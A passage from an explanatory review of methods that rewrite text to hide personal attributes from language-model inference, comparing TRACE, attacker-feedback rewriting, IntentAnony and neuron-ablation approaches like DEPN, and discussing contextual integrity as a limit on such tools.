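The word list might help by pointing the rewriting model to clues it would otherwise miss, or simply by making the model change more of the text. The prompt presents the list as potentially identifying words to anonymize, so ten randomly chosen words would probably also lead to more changes. More changes would lower both attack accuracy and utility, and both did fall.

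Yan and colleagues report neither a control with random words, which could separate the two explanations, nor a list ranked by gradients, which could show whether attention has any advantage over other scores. The fairest comparison would be between lists that lower utility by the same amount.

They did vary the length of the list, without the explanation. Attack accuracy was 33.33% with five words, 31.62% with ten and 34.10% with fifteen. If only the amount of rewriting mattered, fifteen words should have lowered accuracy the most, so this is some evidence that the choice of words matters. But the result with ten words differs from the result with five by only 9 texts, and from the result with fifteen by only 13. The paper also gives no utility scores for the three lengths.

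An example in the paper shows how much TRACE can change. In a comment about James Bond films, the writer mentioned being "a bloke in Montreal", and the attacker guessed that the writer was male. TRACE replaced that phrase with "a person in a city", the Bond films with "famous movies" and the "cool gadgets" with "different possibilities". The attacker then guessed female. "Bloke" was the obvious clue to gender, but TRACE also removed Montreal, which reveals nothing about it.

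In another example, where the attribute was income, the attention list contained words that the explanation had missed. The explanation used the author's mentions of a high income and Zürich prices, and the list added "swiss", the country code "CH" and the German word "WaldGänger". The two aids should complement each other in this way, but "WaldGänger" probably splits into several tokens, and adding up their scores may have helped put it on the list.

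The benefit of TRACE also depended on the rewriting model. When GPT-4o rewrote the same comments and then attacked them, its attack accuracy was 26.67% with TRACE and 25.71% with the method of Staab and colleagues (lower is better). On SynthPAI, a second synthetic dataset, TRACE did better, with an attack accuracy of 33.93% compared with 41.90%. A strong model may already find most of the clues in short comments without a list, and the list may help more with longer profiles.

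### Feedback from an attacker

Staab and colleagues get similar information without attention weights or gradients. One language model acts as the attacker and generates a guess for each attribute, along with its reasoning. A second model uses this output to rewrite the parts of the text that led to the guesses. The attacker then guesses again from the new text alone.

The test used Reddit comments from 426 profiles and covered eight attributes: age, sex, location, occupation, education, relationship status, income and place of birth. GPT-4 guessed correctly in 86.7% of cases from the original texts, and in 66.3% after Microsoft's Azure service had masked names, places and other identifiers. When GPT-4 rewrote the texts with feedback, its accuracy fell to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five, and the rewritten texts still had higher utility than Azure's.

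This study includes the kind of control that TRACE lacks. The same model rewrote the texts with the same prompts but without the attacker's guesses as feedback. After five rounds, the attack was about 10 percentage points more accurate on these texts than on those rewritten with feedback. Two rounds with feedback gave better privacy and better utility than five rounds without it. More rewriting can't explain that result, because it would have lowered utility.

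The stated reasons may be plausible without being faithful. Repeated attacks partly make up for this, in TRACE as well, because if the attacker still guesses correctly after a rewrite, some clue probably remains, regardless of the explanation.

The 50 participants in a user study also rated texts rewritten with feedback higher than Azure's masked texts, both for readability (0.89 out of 1 versus 0.38) and for preserving the meaning (0.73 versus 0.47).

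### Facts that the author wants to share

Some clues are essential to a message. If Marta asks strangers how they cope with a tremor, removing the mention of the tremor would make her question useless, but removing "Røros" would not. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents IntentAnony, a system that tries to make this distinction.

A language model first identifies the author's purpose, such as expressing feelings, sharing information or presenting professional skills. It then guesses the author's attributes. For each guess, it builds an evidence chain, a list of quoted clues with an explanation of how each one supports the guess. The system assigns each attribute one of five exposure levels, depending on the setting and the author's purpose. Finally, the model rewrites the text in a single pass, removing clues that the purpose doesn't require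 and generalizing those that it does.

The formula for combining several purposes seems to contain a mistake. The paper describes the rule as conservative, but higher levels are stricter and the formula takes the minimum, so it would select the least strict level.

IntentAnony also scores words by asking a language model how much each one supports the inference. The paper contrasts these scores with raw attention weights. In its example, words about routines, social habits and living arrangements score high in the original text and lower after rewriting. But the scores only illustrate the system's effect. The evidence chains and exposure levels guide the rewriting, so the results below do not test the word scores.

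The table compares IntentAnony with two of its competitors. DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrote the texts for both language-model methods, carried out the attacks and judged text quality.

| Method | Attack accuracy, Reddit | Utility, Reddit | Attack accuracy, SynthPAI | Utility, SynthPAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 65.0% | 1.000 | 60.7% | 1.000 |
| Azure | 41.1% | 0.833 | 49.9% | 0.807 |
| Feedback from an attacker | 36.5% | 0.789 | 33.4% | 0.721 |
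| IntentAnony | 35.3% | 0.923 | 41.0% | 0.923 |

IntentAnony preserved much more utility than the feedback method on both datasets, but on SynthPAI it also let the attacker infer more. The paper ranks IntentAnony first on both datasets by an overall score, calculated like the relative gain in the budget experiments.

This comparison favours IntentAnony in two ways. The researchers removed texts whose purpose was unclear, which are the hardest for a system that relies on the author's purpose. Two of the five utility measures also count words and phrases shared with the original, so a tool that changes less scores higher. However, IntentAnony scored higher on preserving meaning too, at 0.956 compared with 0.833 on the Reddit texts, and it used about a third as many tokens as the feedback method.

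### Neurons that contribute to a memorized phone number

A language model can also reveal private facts that it memorized during training. *DEPN* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea behind integrated gradients to the probability that the model produces a private string. It scores the neurons in BERT's feed-forward networks instead of the words in the input, so it can't identify which words to hide. But it does show how an attribution method can measure contributions to the leak itself.

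Let Y be the private string, such as a phone number, and X the text around it. The probability that the model produces Y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(Y | X) = Πᵢ P(yᵢ | X).

If a neuron w has the value β when the model reads X, its score is approximately

(β/m) · Σⱼ ∂P(Y | X, w = (j/m)β)/∂w, for j = 1 to m.

The m = 20 steps run from 0 to the neuron's actual value. As with integrated gradients, the exact integral equals the change in probability between those two values. If switching the neuron off lowers the probability of the phone number from 0.08 to 0.02, the neuron's score is 0.06.

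Wu and colleagues' final formula divides each token's gradient by that token's probability. This changes the target from the probability of the string to its logarithm, so the score in the example becomes ln(0.08/0.02) = 1.39. DEPN then sets the highest-scoring neurons to zero. If there are several private strings, DEPN selects neurons for each string and sets those selected most often to zero.

Wu and colleagues trained BERT-base on e-mails from the energy company Enron and selected 20 phone numbers that it had memorized. They measured the leak by exposure, which is higher when the model ranks the true number nearer the top of all possible numbers. Switching off 200 neurons, about 0.5% of the total, lowered average exposure from 15.74 to 9.78. Exposure drops by 1 each time the true number's rank doubles, for example from 10th to 20th, so the true numbers typically ranked about 62 times lower.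 The model's perplexity on other e-mails, where lower means better prediction, rose only from 3.07 to 3.11.

DEPN's reduction in exposure is less impressive when compared with a random control. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered exposure to 12.48, a drop more than half as large as DEPN's, without raising perplexity. The results for names are hard to interpret because Wu and colleagues report values of 1.21 and 1.15 on a measure that, by their own definition, can't exceed 1.

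The effect was also fairly specific to the prompt. In one test, the training e-mails introduced the phone numbers with "Contact me at". DEPN lowered exposure from 12.52 to 9.77 with that prompt, but only from 13.41 to 12.96 with "My phone number is". With 1,000 phone numbers to erase, switching off 2,000 neurons lowered exposure only from 8.32 to 8.03 and raised perplexity to 3.81.

Later results are mixed. *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models* (2024) also found that switching off selected neurons reduced leakage of personal data while preserving predictions of other information. In one test in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) stored a new piece of information in a small set of weights and checked whether localization methods could find it. According to a summary in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using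 Activation Steering* (2025), such methods can find neurons that contribute to a memorized text, but removing those neurons often affects other memorized texts too.

The strongest evidence against DEPN comes from *Prune the Leaky Neurons*, in which Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026) adapted it to Llama and Gemma models they had fine-tuned on texts containing names. Their attacker had to pick the right name for a gap from 50 candidates. DEPN lowered the attacker's accuracy to between 2% and 7%, close to the 2% expected by chance, but it multiplied perplexity on unseen text by 28 to 2,033. A model that predicts text so badly will also forget names. Damage on this scale is hard to dismiss, even though Shaaban and Elmahallawy were promoting a rival method and Wu and colleagues had designed DEPN for BERT.

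The rival method addresses a weakness that word scores share. A neuron may contribute to a name because it stores that name or because it helps with names in general. The method therefore scores each neuron on the original text and again on a version where a label such as "first name" replaces the name. If the two scores are C and C′, it ranks neurons by approximately

(C − C′)/(|C| + |C′|).

A neuron with scores of 0.50 and 0.40 gets 0.11, while one with scores of 0.06 and 0.01 gets 0.71, even though the second contributes much less to the original text.

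In a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, removing 1.6% of neurons in this way lowered the attacker's accuracy on one dataset from 40.86% to 8.64%, without raising perplexity. Removing the same number of random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 21.59%. In the smallest Llama model, random removal did nearly as well (5.98% compared with 4.65%). Removing neurons that the method found using people's names had little effect on the leakage of locations and organizations, so the scores applied only to the kind of fact in the target.

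### Scores for one attacker and one question

Word scores have the same limitation. The model might infer from "Røros" that Marta lives in Norway, while "Kowalczyk" suggests Poland. If the target is the probability of "Norway", the surname may get a negative score, even though it is the most identifying word in the sentence. A tool would have to measure separately how much each word reveals about her identity.

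TRACE makes a new list for each attribute. With ten words for each of eight attributes, the lists could contain 80 different words, more than many comments have. TRACE makes no list for an attribute that nobody asks about. None of these tests included health among the eight attributes, so they provide no direct evidence of how well the tools would hide Marta's tremor.

The results also varied widely between attributes. The next table gives the attack accuracy of Llama-2-13B-Chat before and after TRACE had rewritten the texts.

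| Attribute | Original | After TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 73.61% | 6.94% |
| Place of birth | 83.75% | 15.00% |
| Occupation | 51.06% | 17.02% |
| Relationship status | 57.14% | 28.57% |
| Age | 36.36% | 23.64% |
| Income | 51.25% | 41.25% |
| Gender | 79.25% | 52.83% |

TRACE worked best on places, which a few specific words often give away. The figure for gender is less bad than it looks, because an attacker with two options would be right about half the time by guessing. TRACE failed more clearly on income, where the attack prompt offers five options and the attacker was still right in 41% of cases.

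Some correct guesses don't depend on any particular clue. Staab and colleagues describe a text about shades of lipstick. The rewriting model had removed every mention of the author being a woman, but the attacker still guessed her gender from the topic. They leave open whether such a text counts as anonymous. Scoring words can't settle that question, because only removing the topic would prevent the guess.

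A stronger attacker may use clues that a weaker one misses. On the comments that GPT-3.5 had rewritten with TRACE, Llama-2-7B-Chat guessed 22.48% of attributes correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed 33.90%. TRACE takes its attention scores from Llama-2-7B-Chat, the weaker of the two. Staab and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as the attacker that provides the feedback, and that it offers no guarantee against a more capable attacker or one with background knowledge. For example, a neighbour who knows that only one woman in Røros has a tremor could identify her from those details without her name or a language model.

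Scores for single words can also mislead, even with the right attacker and question, because clues combine. Staab and colleagues give the example "I was 9 when the first iPhone was released. Now I am 25". Either sentence is enough to work out the writer's age. As with the redundant words discussed earlier, each can get a leave-one-out score near 0, even though a tool has to hide both.

The comment about the left shark has the opposite structure. The shark identifies the event, and the walk after final exams suggests the author lived nearby. If the attacker needs both clues, both score high, and a tool that hides every high-scoring clue would remove twice as much as necessary. Repeating the attack after each change reveals the second clue to the author's age and shows that hiding one clue to the location was enough.

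### Who receives the text

Even a perfect score for how much a word reveals would not show whether the reader should know the fact. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (October 2026) bases this objection on contextual integrity, a theory that defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on who shares what, about whom, with whom, for what purpose and under what conditions.

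If Marta's doctor sends the sentence about her tremor to a neurologist, "tremor" is the reason for sending it, but the word could harm her if the same sentence reaches her employer. An attacker would get the same answer from the text in both cases. Every attention weight and gradient would also be the same, because these scores don't take the recipient or the purpose as input.

The paper argues that researchers mostly ignore such differences. Of 31 papers on protecting prompts, more than three-quarters proposed a method for all uses of language models, and more than half did not discuss its limitations. The 11 publicly available tools examined were all for general chatbot use. The paper suggests that removing sensitive words may be enough for someone who wants help with casual e-mails, but not for a company that handles confidential documents.

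Once someone has decided which facts to keep from which reader, scoring words by simulating an attack from a similar reader is still a reasonable way to look for the ones that reveal those facts. But the objection means that a tool can't make that decision by measuring influence alone.

IntentAnony partly accounts for context, because its exposure levels depend on the setting and the author's purpose. But someone has to choose those levels in advance. The October paper criticizes earlier attempts to apply contextual integrity for using fixed norms, taken from laws, surveys or the researchers' own judgement, which can't adapt as social expectations change. The same criticism seems to apply to IntentAnony's levels.
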